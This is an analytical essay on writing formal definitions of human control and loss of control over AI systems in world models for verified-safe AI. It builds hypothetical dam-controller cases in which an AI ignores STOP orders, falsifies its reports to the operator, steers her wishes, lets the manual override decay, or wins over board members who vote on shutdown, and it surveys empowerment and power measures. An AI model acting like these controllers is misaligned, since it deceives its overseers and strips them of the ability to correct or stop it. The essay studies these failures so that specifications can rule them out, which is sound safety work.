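# Defining human control and loss of control in a formal world model

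## Why loss of control needs a definition and what a world model offers to write it in

In AI safety, loss of control means that people can no longer steer or stop the AI systems around them, or can no longer decide how their own affairs go. Some experts think it could lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, while others find such outcomes implausible. One family of proposals would rule out loss of control by having a computer prove mathematically, before an AI system acts, that the system's behaviour keeps the world within acceptable limits. Such a proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved, but there is no agreed exact definition of loss of control. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss-of-control events from public sources, called the term "poorly defined to date".

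### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal is called guaranteed safe AI, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave it a general form with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically which states the world can be in and how the actions of people and AI systems change them. A *safety specification* formally states which states or courses of events are acceptable. A *verifier* checks or proves that the AI system meets the specification in the world model. If the verifier can establish this, nobody has to understand how the AI system works inside. The motivation for this approach is that testing finds only the failures it happens to provoke. Evaluators spent months testing ChatGPT, for example, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

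Machine-learning researchers also use "world model" for a neural network that predicts what an agent will observe next. Such a network can predict well and still be unsuitable for proofs about safety. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone, since errors in memory, evaluation or feedback also affect decisions. A verifier needs a model that can be analysed formally, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models of this kind.

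A verifier's proof applies to the model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a rule for what it implies about the world. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million. Even a flawless proof therefore gives little assurance over long periods if the model is mediocre, and long periods are what matter for loss of control.

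One objection is that the world may be too complicated to model well enough. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions, which can at least be written down in a model. They also argue that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because the worrying loss-of-control scenarios involve AI systems that carry out complicated plans reliably. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI system's plan can succeed using a model that no person can read, and the same paper doubts that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable.

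The idea has had public funding since 2024, when the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body, launched a programme called Safeguarded AI under Dalrymple's direction. At the time, ARIA spoke of a "gatekeeper" AI and of guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the programme had dropped its machine-learning track because general AI models would soon have most of the needed abilities anyway. In May 2026 the new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which runs to the end of 2027, now focuses on general tools for modelling and proof, and will try them first on cybersecurity. Ammann's list of candidate applications runs from cryptographic libraries to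 clinical trials but does not include a specification of human control.

Her account nevertheless makes the need for a definition more pressing. Ammann expects that as AI agents take over the search for proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. If a specification states the wrong condition, making proofs easier to produce doesn't correct it.

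Even harm is hard to define formally. A rule that an AI system must never harm a person needs formal definitions of harm and causation, and Dalrymple and colleagues grant that neither is easy to provide, though theoretical proposals exist. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the world model has to contain them, and people disagree about borderline cases. The rule could instead forbid only advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. A measurable proxy for harm may track actual harm in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the proxy, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues mention similar problems with guaranteeing that an AI system always follows human instructions.

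Their scale of specifications runs from Level 0, which is no specification, to Level 7, which completely encodes everything people might want in every context. A control condition would probably belong at Level 6, with other hand-written specifications of broad properties that take great effort to express. It is still attractive because people who remain in control can correct whatever the specification left out, which might make Level 7 unnecessary.

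### Why no gauge measures control

Some harms can be defined by the value of a variable. To keep a reactor below a certain temperature, or a patient's radiation dose below a certain limit, an engineer includes the temperature or dose in each state of the model and has the verifier compare it with a threshold. People may disagree about the threshold, but once it is set, the verifier can tell whether a state satisfies the rule by looking at that state alone.

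Control depends on what would have happened under other orders, so a log of what did happen can't always show whether someone had it. Suppose an operator runs a dam together with an AI controller, an example that later sections also use. The gate has four positions, from 0 (closed) to 3 (fully open). The operator can ask for a position, or she can give a STOP order, on which the controller should switch itself off and leave the gate to her. On Monday she asks for position 2 every hour, and the gate stays at 2 all day. Overnight someone installs new software that holds the gate at 2 whatever she orders, STOP included. On Tuesday she again asks for 2 every hour. The logs for the two days show the same requests, the same gate positions and, if the river is steady, the same water levels. Yet she was in control only on Monday. If she had asked for 0, the gate would have closed on Monday and stayed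 at 2 on Tuesday, but the logs don't show this difference because she never asked.

The line that carries the STOP order was intact on both days, so a variable for its condition would be worth adding to the model but would not distinguish the two days. The new software changed how the controller responds to orders. A STOP order protects the dam only if the line works, the controller complies and the operator can tell that something is wrong.

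### What the working definitions define

Regulators and safety researchers need some definition in the meantime. The one with the most legal weight is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that makers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition concerns control over the software, so an operator who can direct, modify and shut down the controller has control, whatever happens to the river. The chapter lists harmful manipulation as a separate risk. If the controller's messages persuade the operator never to press STOP, she still has the ability to press it, on the plain wording of the definition.

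*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, describes AI systems that "operate outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This is circular as a definition of control because it uses the term itself, but it adds how hard it is to regain control to the concept. If the controller ignores STOP for an hour until an electrician pulls a fuse, the European wording plausibly applies during that hour and the report's wording does not.

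The phrase about recovery has changed. The 2025 edition, as *Signals in the Noise* quotes it, had "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps that wording. The two versions need different formulas. A formula for "no path" must test whether the model contains any recovery at all, while one for "extremely costly" needs a measure of how costly recovery is and a threshold. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole taxonomy on the distinction between costly and impossible recovery. The two official texts also cover different events. Bengio and colleagues confine their section to active loss, in which AI systems undermine oversight, whereas the Singapore document also counts people passively ceding control.

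Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think most of this literature is wrong to focus on whether people have lost control of the AI, because people ultimately care about other things, such as a reliable supply of food. On their definition, a party is in control if it can choose goals that it could plausibly reach, and then reach them reliably. A goal that is "a foregone conclusion" does not count. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a non-empty set of such states. Humanity therefore does not control the sunrise, which is a foregone conclusion, and a lottery winner was not in control of winning, because they could not have won reliably.

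On this view, people can lose control even if no AI system gains it. One of their examples is a court system overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence, which could happen even if every model involved would shut down on request. A town could also keep control of its water without commanding the dam controller, as long as the controller serves the town's goals and keeps doing so when they change. Their definition is the closest of the three to a formula, since a set of states is already a mathematical object. But they deliberately leave "plausible" and "reliable" to be defined by the context and by whoever sets the goal, and a verifier needs numbers for both terms.

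The three texts name three different objects of control: command over an AI system, a path back to command, and the ability to set and achieve goals. If a flood jams the gate, the operator can still shut the controller down, so she has not lost control under the European or the international wording. But she can no longer achieve her goal of keeping the valley dry, and Chin and colleagues would say she has lost control of it. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) instead consider control lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Requiring prediction is a strict condition, since anyone can switch off a chess program whose next move they could not have guessed.

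### Four blanks

A *control predicate* is a formal condition that is true when people are in control and false when they are not. These sentences cannot be translated directly into control predicates, because each leaves out something a formula must specify: who is in control, of what, against whom, or for how long.

| Definition | Who | Of what | Against whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
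| European Commission | "humans" | directing, modifying and shutting down a model | the model | not stated |
| Bengio and colleagues | anyone at all | one or more general-purpose AI systems | those systems | until recovery is extremely costly or impossible |
| Chin and colleagues | a person, a group or humanity, named case by case | a goal, as a set of world states | anything that disturbs the pursuit of the goal | while the goal lasts, with the power to re-set it |
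| Uuk and colleagues | the developers | the AI system's behaviour | the system | not stated |

The wording in the "who" column affects which cases count as loss of control. If a thief takes over the dam controller, the town would say it had lost control, but the international report's condition is not met because the controller is not outside *anyone's* control. For this reason, Chin and colleagues insist that control is always relative to a particular party. They also insist that it is relative to a level, since losing a minor goal need not mean losing the larger one it served.

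People can control the software, the gate, the water level or the harvest downstream. Each item in this list is closer than the last to what they care about, but it also requires the model to include more of the world, which can make the error ε larger.

The entry under "against whom" is the easiest to overlook. Monday's operator is in control against Monday's controller, which its programmers built to obey her orders. She is in control against any software that someone might load onto the same machine only if STOP cuts the power by a route that the software cannot touch. That is a much stronger property, and it holds even if the designers were mistaken about how their AI system behaves. Requiring control against every possible opponent and accident would be absurd, because nobody is in control of a dam against every possible earthquake. A usable predicate therefore has to specify which opponents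 and accidents it covers.

This report calls a period without control a *lapse* if people can recover from it and a *loss* if they cannot. Official texts use "loss of control" for both. The formal definition of "can recover" comes later because it needs more than these definitions supply.

### States, actions, policies and traces

A world model provides the terms to fill in the blanks. A *state* s describes the situation at one moment, in as much detail as the model has. For the dam, a state only needs to record the gate position and whether the controller is on, so there are 4 × 2 = 8 states. At each step, the operator takes an action h, which is one of her four requests or STOP, and the controller takes an action a, which either sets the gate to one of four positions or switches the controller off. Once the controller is off, the gate follows the operator's requests.

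*Transitions* are changes from one state to the next, and T(s′ | s, h, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the two parties take actions h and a in state s. Suppose the gate is at 2, the controller tries to set it to 0, and the motor jams 1% of the time. Then T is 0.99 for the state with the gate at 0 and 0.01 for the state with the gate still at 2.

Each party receives *observations* and may not see the state itself. The operator reads a dial, and the controller receives her orders and can act on them at the next step. A *policy* is a rule, possibly a random one, for what a person or AI system does given what it observes. The operator's policy is π_H and the controller's is π_A. Running both policies in the model produces a *trace*, which is one complete sequence of events: s₀, h₀, a₀, s₁, h₁, a₁, and so on.

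In these terms, the two days at the dam had the same T and π_H but different policies π_A. Monday's policy sets the gate to the last position the operator asked for and switches the controller off on STOP. Tuesday's policy always sets the gate to 2. As long as the operator asks for 2, both policies give the same trace. Any condition that depends only on the actual trace must therefore classify both days the same way, and it will be wrong about one of them.

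The formal definition in Dalrymple and colleagues' appendix allows a better specification. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a whole policy together with a whole world model, so it can account for what would follow from orders that nobody gave. But their world model takes only the AI system's action as input. They suggest treating people as *nondeterminism*, which means that the model allows a set of possible behaviours for each person and the verifier must confirm the specification for every behaviour in that set. This is prudent for harm, since the valley should stay dry whatever the operator does. Control, however, concerns whether anything depends on what she does, and this treatment leaves that out. Her action needs to be a separate input to the transition function, which is why T above includes h.

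Observations matter for a similar reason. If a formula lets π_H depend on the true state, π_H may use information the operator doesn't have. For example, a third controller might comply with every STOP order but also drive the dial, which shows 2 while the gate is at 3. Some function from states to actions stops this controller at the right moment, but the operator can't follow it because she can't tell from what she sees when that moment has come.

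## Nine test cases that a definition of control must sort correctly

It makes sense to test a control predicate on small cases where people mostly agree about the answer before trusting it in a model too large to check by eye. The nine cases here are all versions of the dam. The predicate has to be false when the software doesn't carry out the operator's commands, false when her dial gives false readings, and true when nothing is wrong.

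In each version the AI controller sends the operator an hourly report of the river's height, the gate's position and the flow into the valley, and she replies with a gate position or STOP. She wants a particular result, such as a dry meadow for the town fair or full irrigation ditches, and orders the position that should produce it, judging by the reports. After sending STOP, she sets the gate herself with a hand crank.

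| Case | What happens | Are people in control? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Working controls | Reports are true, the gate goes where she orders, and STOP and the crank work. | Yes |
| 2. Cut line | No order reaches the controller, STOP included, and it sets the gate by its own program. | No |
| 3. False reports | The gate obeys, but the controller falsifies its reports so that position 2 always looks right, whatever result she wants. | No |
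| 4. Changed wishes | Reports are true and the gate obeys, but the controller has gradually made her want position 2. | Probably not (disputed) |
| 5. Costly stop | The gate obeys and STOP disconnects the controller, but the controller has let the crank rust. The gate then sticks and the town floods. | No |
| 6. Right guess | The controller ignores every order, STOP included, yet the gate is always where she wants it. | Probably not (disputed) |
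| 7. Slow hand-over | Each day the staff agree to give up one manual skill, until nobody can run the dam. | At first yes, at the end no |
| 8. Drought | The river is so low that every position gives the same flow, through no act of the controller. | Yes, as far as the controller goes |
| 9. Captured board | STOP needs two of three votes, and the controller has won over some board members. | Not once it has won over two |

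### The easier verdicts

The working controls case rules out definitions so strict that nobody is ever in control. Three of the other cases fit the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's comparison of freedom to the number of doors open to a person. Pettit (2009), in *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, notes that someone can interfere with a door by locking it, jamming it or hiding it. The cut line locks every door the operator has, and the rusted crank jams the one marked STOP. The false reports hide three of the four gate positions. The operator could order 0 and the gate would close, but she never sees a reason to. Chin and colleagues treat control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and in the false reports case only the sensing has failed.

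In Costly stop, the operator can shut the controller down only by flooding the town. On the European Commission's wording she has kept the ability to stop it, but most people would still say that this ability is no use to her. Every STOP involves some harm or effort, if only an hour at the crank, so someone has to decide how much is too much. The model also needs a variable for whether the crank works, which doubles the dam's eight states to sixteen. Without that variable, Costly stop and Working controls are the same case.

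In the drought, the operator's orders make no difference to the flow, just as when the line is cut. In *Freedom of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1987) discusses a similar case, in which a person goes hungry because wages are low, though nobody has stopped him from looking for better work. Sen says this person's negative freedom (the absence of interference by others) may be intact while his positive freedom (what he can actually do or be) is not. For Berlin, the cause mattered. According to *The Meaning and Value of Freedom*, he counted poverty as unfreedom if unjust social arrangements had produced it, even unintentionally, but regarded the victims of a natural food crisis as merely unable to eat. By his test, the verdict on the dam would change if the controller had carelessly emptied the reservoir in spring.

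Chin and colleagues would presumably count the drought, like the gate jammed by a flood, as a loss of control over her goal. That is a reasonable use of the word, but a specification for an AI system must establish whether the AI system took anything away from her, and in the drought it did not. A crank rusted by ordinary damp is still a loss of control, because a useless crank leaves her dependent on the controller however it came to rust, whereas a drought gives nobody any power over her.

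The slow hand-over of the dam is an example of what the safety literature calls passive loss of control. Uuk and colleagues describe people delegating decisions under competitive pressure, or out of trust, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. If running the dam takes thirty skills and the staff lose one a day, they are plainly in control on day 1 and plainly not on day 30, but no single day marks the change. The staff agreed each day to lose one skill, but nobody ever agreed to lose them all, so consenting to every step may not mean that they stayed in control throughout. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, hold that a person's responsibility should match both their authority over a system and their ability to control it. By day 30 the operator still has her authority but has lost the ability. This is a lapse rather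 than a loss if the staff could relearn the work in time.

In the captured board case, suppose that each free member, meaning one the controller has not won over, votes for a needed STOP 90% of the time, independently of the others, and that a captured member never does. With three free members, a needed STOP passes 97.2% of the time. With two, it passes 81% of the time, since both must vote for it, and with one it never passes. Capturing a single member therefore weakens the board's control without ending it. The verdict has to be about the board because no member ever had control alone.

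### Right guess: well served without a say

Suppose the operator wants position 2 and the gate is at 2. Thomas Hobbes would have seen no loss here. In a dispute that Pettit recounts, Hobbes held that a closed tennis court does not impede a man who has no wish to play. Standard consumer theory, as Sen points out, likewise counts a buyer as exactly as well off if every option except the one she would have chosen disappears. Sen replies that this may be true of her interests, but the extent of her freedom is a separate matter.

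A better defence of the case uses another of Sen's examples, which Pettit develops in *Capability and Freedom* (2001). Doctors respect an unconscious patient's wish to avoid a certain treatment, although they think this reduces the chance of recovery. The patient gives no order, but their wish decides what happens. Sen concludes that the patient's liberty is well served, and Pettit agrees that a person can be free on an issue without personally making the choice, as long as their preference settles it. If that is right, an operator whose wishes move the gate may have control even though her orders do nothing.

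Pettit, however, also requires that she get what she wants because she wants it, and that this hold whatever she wants. A controller that sets the gate by the price of electricity and happens to match her wishes fails this condition, because she would still have got 2 if she had wanted 0. A controller that correctly infers her wishes from her diary and habits passes it. But she must also not depend on anyone's favour. Pettit allows for "virtual" control, in which other people run things and she goes along only because she gets what she wants, and would step in if that changed. In Right guess she cannot step in, because the controller ignores STOP as well.

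In his 2009 lecture, Pettit states the point in probabilities. He reads Berlin as requiring only that interference be unlikely whichever option a person chooses, and he adds that it must remain unlikely even if the power-holder turns hostile. Suppose the controller misreads the operator's wishes in 1% of hours. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that a bad update has turned it against her, in which case it always blocks her. The chance that it thwarts her in a given hour is 0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 1, or about 1.1%. This is low, but after a bad update the chance is 100%, and nothing she does can lower it. If she had a STOP that cut the power and failed one time in a hundred, that chance would fall to about 1% once she noticed the problem.

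Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to superintelligent AI. He argues that a kind owner's pet is still a pet, and that an AI system able to override people at will would dominate them even if it never wanted to override them. He considers an AI that asks people what they want and then does it, but objects that citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, while the literature on superintelligence assumes that people could not overthrow a superintelligence. He would accept an AI system designed so that it could never want to act against human interests, but he doubts that anyone could impose such limits.

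Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument would give people a reason to hope that God does not exist, since nobody could depose God either. Luck then imagines a humanity corrupted by luxury that decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. The attack goes ahead if humanity's friendly AI cannot act against human interests, but an AI that can do so stops it. Luck thinks the future in which the AI stops the attack is better, all things considered. He compares the AI's power to that of parents, who rightly dominate their children, though he does not claim that adults are like children. He is also not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

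Luck agrees with Sparrow that people in Right guess would be less free, and denies only that this must be bad. Similarly, if the dam operator orders position 3 in order to flood a rival's orchard and the controller refuses, the valley is better off but she has less control. Nyholm (2022) points out in *A new control problem?* that control is not always good to have, since people admire self-control but condemn one person's complete control over another. A control predicate should therefore classify the operator as overruled even when overruling her was right. Whether the specification should require her control in such a case is a separate decision, and it is easier to make if the predicate doesn't presuppose an answer.

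The phrase "meaningful human control", which comes from debates about autonomous weapons, does not determine whether Right guess counts as control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give two necessary conditions: the system's behaviour must vary with the relevant human reasons, and at least one person who designs or uses the system must properly understand it. Right guess can meet both. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) uses the same phrase but also requires that people can intervene and that their decisions take effect. Right guess fails this requirement.

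"Probably not" is a sensible verdict mainly because STOP does not work. If STOP worked and the controller ignored only the orders for positions, the operator would have something close to Pettit's virtual control, and many people would change their answer.

### Changed wishes: in charge of everything except what she wants

There is a good argument that the operator is still in control when her wishes have changed. If she wanted position 0, the gate would close. If she distrusted the controller, she could stop it, so she doesn't depend on its cooperation. Everything it told her was true. All wishes have some source, and she also got some of hers from her training, her predecessor and her neighbours. If people lost control whenever true information changed their minds, nobody who had ever learned anything would be in control.

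The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* contrasts liberty as the number of open doors with liberty as "going through the right doors for the right reasons". A predicate based on right reasons also raises a political worry, because someone must decide which of the operator's reasons are right, and whoever does so gains power over her.

On the other side, Berlin observed that if freedom meant getting what one wants, a prisoner could become free by learning to like his cell. This doesn't refute the defence directly, because the prisoner's door is locked and the operator's doors are all open, but it does show that a match between wishes and outcomes is poor evidence of control. Sen makes a similar point about a disabled person who has become resigned to being unable to move about. The person may be content, and the contentment hides what the person lacks.

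The argument from Chin and colleagues applies more directly to this case. Their definition includes setting goals, which AI systems can interfere with, for example when recommender systems draw people towards unproductive goals. If the controller chose what the operator wished for and then obeyed her, the path from her order to the gate is intact, but her order originated in the controller.

The verdict depends largely on how the controller changed her mind. If it showed her a century of flood records and she concluded that position 2 was safest, most people would say she had learned something. But if it praised her whenever she ordered 2 and raised the alternatives only when she was tired, most would say it had steered her, even though every report was true. The verdict "probably not" applies to the steering version, and anyone who uses the case should say which version they mean.

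### Two errors with different costs

A missed loss occurs when the predicate is true although people have lost control, so a verifier may certify a controller that ignores STOP. A false alarm occurs when the predicate is false although people are in control, so the verifier rejects a harmless system. For example, a predicate that classified drought as loss of control would prevent every dam controller from running through a dry summer.

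Someone writing a specification has to decide which error is worse, and by how much. Suppose a missed loss is k times as bad as a false alarm, and p is the probability that a doubtful case is a real loss. Accepting the system has an expected harm of p × k and rejecting it one of 1 − p, so rejection is better when p is above 1/(k + 1). If k is 10, the threshold is about 9%. If k is 1,000, it is about 0.1%, so even a small chance that Changed wishes or Right guess is a real loss is enough to treat it as one.

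Uuk and colleagues give a reason to set k high when they argue that a loss of control may be irreversible, whereas weak evidence can be improved. They also warn regulators not to divert resources from better-established risks, so on their view false alarms do harm too. How much harm an error does depends on what the predicate is used for. If it is used only to decide whether to install a controller, a false alarm means doing without one. If it triggers STOP automatically while the dam is running, a false alarm floods the town if the dam's crank is rusted.

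How bad it is to miss a loss of control depends partly on why losing control is bad. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the common view that it is a hazardous state, which may or may not lead to harm, from the view that it is a harm in itself. An hour of Right guess does no damage on the first view as long as the guess is right, but every such hour is a harm on the second. How bad a miss is also depends on whether people can recover control. Staff will probably notice a cut line within hours and repair it, but by the time they notice a slow hand-over there may be nobody left to teach the skills.

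Comparing pairs of cases that differ in one respect is more useful for finding where a predicate goes wrong than counting correct verdicts out of nine. Working controls and Changed wishes can have the same reports, orders and response to any order she might give, and differ only in how she came to want what she wants. A formula that leaves out the history of her wishes must therefore give both the same verdict. The cut line and the drought both make her orders useless for changing the flow, so a formula has to include the cause to separate them. The pairs also guard against a formula with nine exceptions written into it, which would pass every case as stated but could fail if a detail changed.

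## Measuring control by the outcomes people can reach

The easiest way to tell working controls from the cut line is to count the different flows into the valley that the operator can produce. She can produce four when the controls work, but only the one the controller's program was going to produce anyway when the line is cut. Researchers have refined this count into measures that also cover unreliable gates, long series of orders and more than one person. Adding a threshold, such as "at least 1 bit", turns each measure into a control predicate.

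### Empowerment

The best known of these measures is *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed in 2005 as an all-purpose goal for artificial agents. One of their inspirations was the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players saw the value of having many moves available. Counting moves is too crude in general, because two moves can have the same result and one move can have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and his co-authors therefore borrowed a quantity from the theory of communication. The operator's order is treated like a signal, and the later state of the dam like the message that arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest amount of information that the signal can carry:

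E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is her action and S′ is the state that follows. H(S′) is the uncertainty about that state, in bits, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows her action. The maximum is over every probability distribution p(a) over her actions, so the result doesn't depend on how she usually behaves.

Let S′ be the flow into the valley an hour after the order. With working controls, an operator who picks each position equally often creates 2 bits of uncertainty about the flow, and knowing her order removes all of it, so her empowerment is 2 bits. With the line cut, her order carries no information about the flow, so her empowerment is 0. It is also 0 in the drought, when only one flow is possible. If the gate is faulty and one order in ten sends it to a wrong position, with each of the three equally likely, knowing the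 order leaves 0.63 bits of uncertainty. Her empowerment is then 1.37 bits, nearly a third less than with working controls.

Because its formula takes a maximum, empowerment distinguishes the two days that look the same in the dam's logs. Monday's operator had 2 bits and Tuesday's had 0, although both ordered position 2 all day. Much recent work drops the maximum and uses *effective empowerment*, which is the information that people's actions carry given what they actually tend to do. Both days score 0 on this measure because an order that never varies carries no information. Effective empowerment is easier to estimate, but it can't serve as a control predicate because it doesn't distinguish days like these.

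Empowerment also depends on the choice of S′. Klyubin and his co-authors measured what arrives at the agent's own sensors, so an influence that the agent never perceives doesn't count. On their definition, an operator whose only instrument is a dial stuck at 2 would have no empowerment, even if the gate moved as she commanded. Later versions mostly use the state of the world. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds a matrix, also called a sensor, that picks out the components of the state an agent wants to control. The choice of S′ can change whether the operator counts as having control. If S′ is the gate's position instead of the flow, she has 2 bits in the drought. If S′ also includes whether the controller is on, and she has two hours to act, she can reach all eight states of the dam and has 3 bits.

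Empowerment also depends on the time allowed. Suppose the control panel made her enter each position as two binary digits, one per hour, and the gate moved only after the second. Her one-hour empowerment would be 0 and her two-hour empowerment 2 bits, although the gate and the river would be the same. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) object in *Conservative Agency* that empowerment is too sensitive to how actions are encoded, and they may have had this kind of case in mind.

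### Counting attainable goals

Empowerment counts outcomes whether or not anyone could want them. Heitzig and Potham proposed a measure that starts from goals in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). They derived a revised form of it from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They want AI systems to pursue human power as their objective, but the measure can be used without giving AI systems that objective.

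A goal g is a set of states, as it was for Chin and colleagues. "The meadow stays dry" might be the set of states in which the flow is at one of its two lowest levels. The next ingredient is C(s, g), the chance that a person in state s would attain g if she tried to. It is 1 if s already belongs to g and 0 if the process has ended without reaching g. Otherwise it is a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, times the expected value of C in the next state. The AI system's policy stays the same whichever goal she pursues, and a model of human behaviour, which can include mistakes, supplies her actions. Her power is then

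I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)², summed over all the goals in a chosen list.

We can define four goals for the dam, one for each flow an hour from now, and ignore discounting. With working controls, she can attain each goal for certain, so the sum is 4 and her power is 2 bits. With the faulty gate, her chance of attaining each goal is 0.9, so the sum is 4 × 0.9² = 3.24 and her power is 1.70 bits. With the line cut and the gate held at 2, one goal is certain and the other three are impossible, so the sum is 1 and her power is 0 bits.

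The form of the equation follows from seven axioms. Four of them force the score to depend on a sum with one term per goal:

- relabelling the goals changes nothing;
- raising any chance raises the score;
- a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which of them ranks higher;
- adding an unattainable goal changes nothing.

A fifth axiom rewards reliability by requiring the score to rise when some chance of success shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. The sixth requires the ranking of situations to stay the same when all goals are delayed equally, which forces each term to be a power of C with an exponent above 1. The last requires scores to add up across independent situations, such as two separate dams, and only a logarithm has this property.

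Two of these axioms are easy to dispute. Because of the preference for reliability, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice among four outcomes that can each be achieved half the time is worth 0, though some people would prefer the four. Under the relabelling rule, preventing a flood counts as much as getting slightly more water into a ditch. Heitzig and Potham mention that weights based on beliefs about people's goals could replace the plain sum, but an AI system would then have to form such beliefs, which they wanted to avoid.

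The axioms leave the exponent open, and 2 is chosen for reasons of symmetry. A person who can attain any of k separate goals at will scores log₂ k bits whatever the exponent. If chance alone picks the goal, and all k are equally likely, the exponent 2 gives her a score of −log₂ k. A dam with a cut line and a gate that moves at random therefore scores −2 bits, while the same dam with its gate stuck at position 2 scores 0, although the operator is equally helpless at both. A gate that moves as ordered half the time and otherwise goes to a random wrong position also scores 0, since 4 × 0.5² = 1, so no threshold on this score can distinguish it from the stuck gate. Empowerment does distinguish them, at 0.21 bits for the partly working gate and 0 for the stuck one.

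The goal-based score has the advantage that it can allow for human error. Suppose each option in a menu leads to a different goal, and a person is about 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as each of the others. Her power is greatest when the menu has 19 options, and she then picks the one she wants about 53% of the time. Each option added beyond 19 lowers her power, although it still raises her empowerment.

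Theorems link the two measures in both directions. Heitzig and Potham proved that if a fully rational person makes a single choice, every outcome counts as a goal and the exponent is 1, her power is at least as large as her empowerment. For the faulty gate, power is 1.85 bits and empowerment is 1.37 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that goal-based power guarantees a minimum of empowerment, provided that no course of events satisfies two goals and no goal is certain to be met from the start. The proof uses an observer who guesses from events which goal the person was pursuing. If the person usually attains her goals, the observer usually guesses right, so events must carry information about her goal, and that information could only have reached the world through her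 actions. By the paper's formula, the faulty gate's 1.70 bits of goal-based power guarantee at least 1.00 bit of empowerment.

High empowerment, however, doesn't guarantee a high goal-based score. Suppose someone rewires the dam's panel so that ordering 0 gives 1, ordering 1 gives 2, ordering 2 gives 3 and ordering 3 gives 0. The operator's empowerment is still 2 bits, because each order still has its own result. If she still orders the number she wants in the behavioural model, she attains no goal, and her goal-based score is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity. If the model includes her learning the new wiring, the score returns to 2 bits. The score should change in this way, since she has lost control until she learns the new wiring, but this makes a verifier's result depend on how accurately it models the way people learn.

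Even without such tricks, the measures often disagree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random one-step situations in which every outcome was a goal. The rank correlation between empowerment and the minimum derived from goal-based power was 0.58.

### Combining several people

An AI system that serves a whole town could raise one person's score by lowering another's. The formula that Heitzig and Potham use to combine individual scores is

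P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I(s)), summed over people,

where ξ sets how strongly the formula resists inequality. With ξ = 1, the value they chose in 2025, two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of −log₂(¼ + ¼) = 1 bit. If one has 4 bits and the other 0, the total number of bits is the same but the combined score is −log₂(1/16 + 1), or about −0.09. With ξ = 1 the combined score can never exceed that of the least powerful person.

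This form also comes from axioms. Under one, moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the score, and under another, adding an all-powerful person to the group leaves it unchanged. The form is meant to protect what Heitzig and Potham call a person's last binary choice. If two people have 1 bit of power each and the AI system takes one person's bit away, no gain for the other can make up for the loss.

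The protection weakens quickly in larger groups, though. Three people with 1 bit each have a combined score of −0.58. If the AI system leaves one of them with nothing and gives the other two 3 bits each, the score rises to −0.32. In general, the loss of one person's last bit outweighs any gain to k other people if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against the interests of a thousand others therefore requires a ξ of about 10, and the combined score then depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power.

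The combined score also falls whenever the population grows. Four people with 2 bits each score 0, and eight such people score −1, though nobody has lost anything. Under a fixed threshold, a growing town would eventually count as having lost control. This doesn't matter when comparing two policies that affect the same people, which is the formula's purpose, but a control predicate would have to adjust for population size. Because the formula starts from individual scores, it also leaves out what people can do only together, such as passing a STOP order by a vote.

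### Measuring a loss against a baseline

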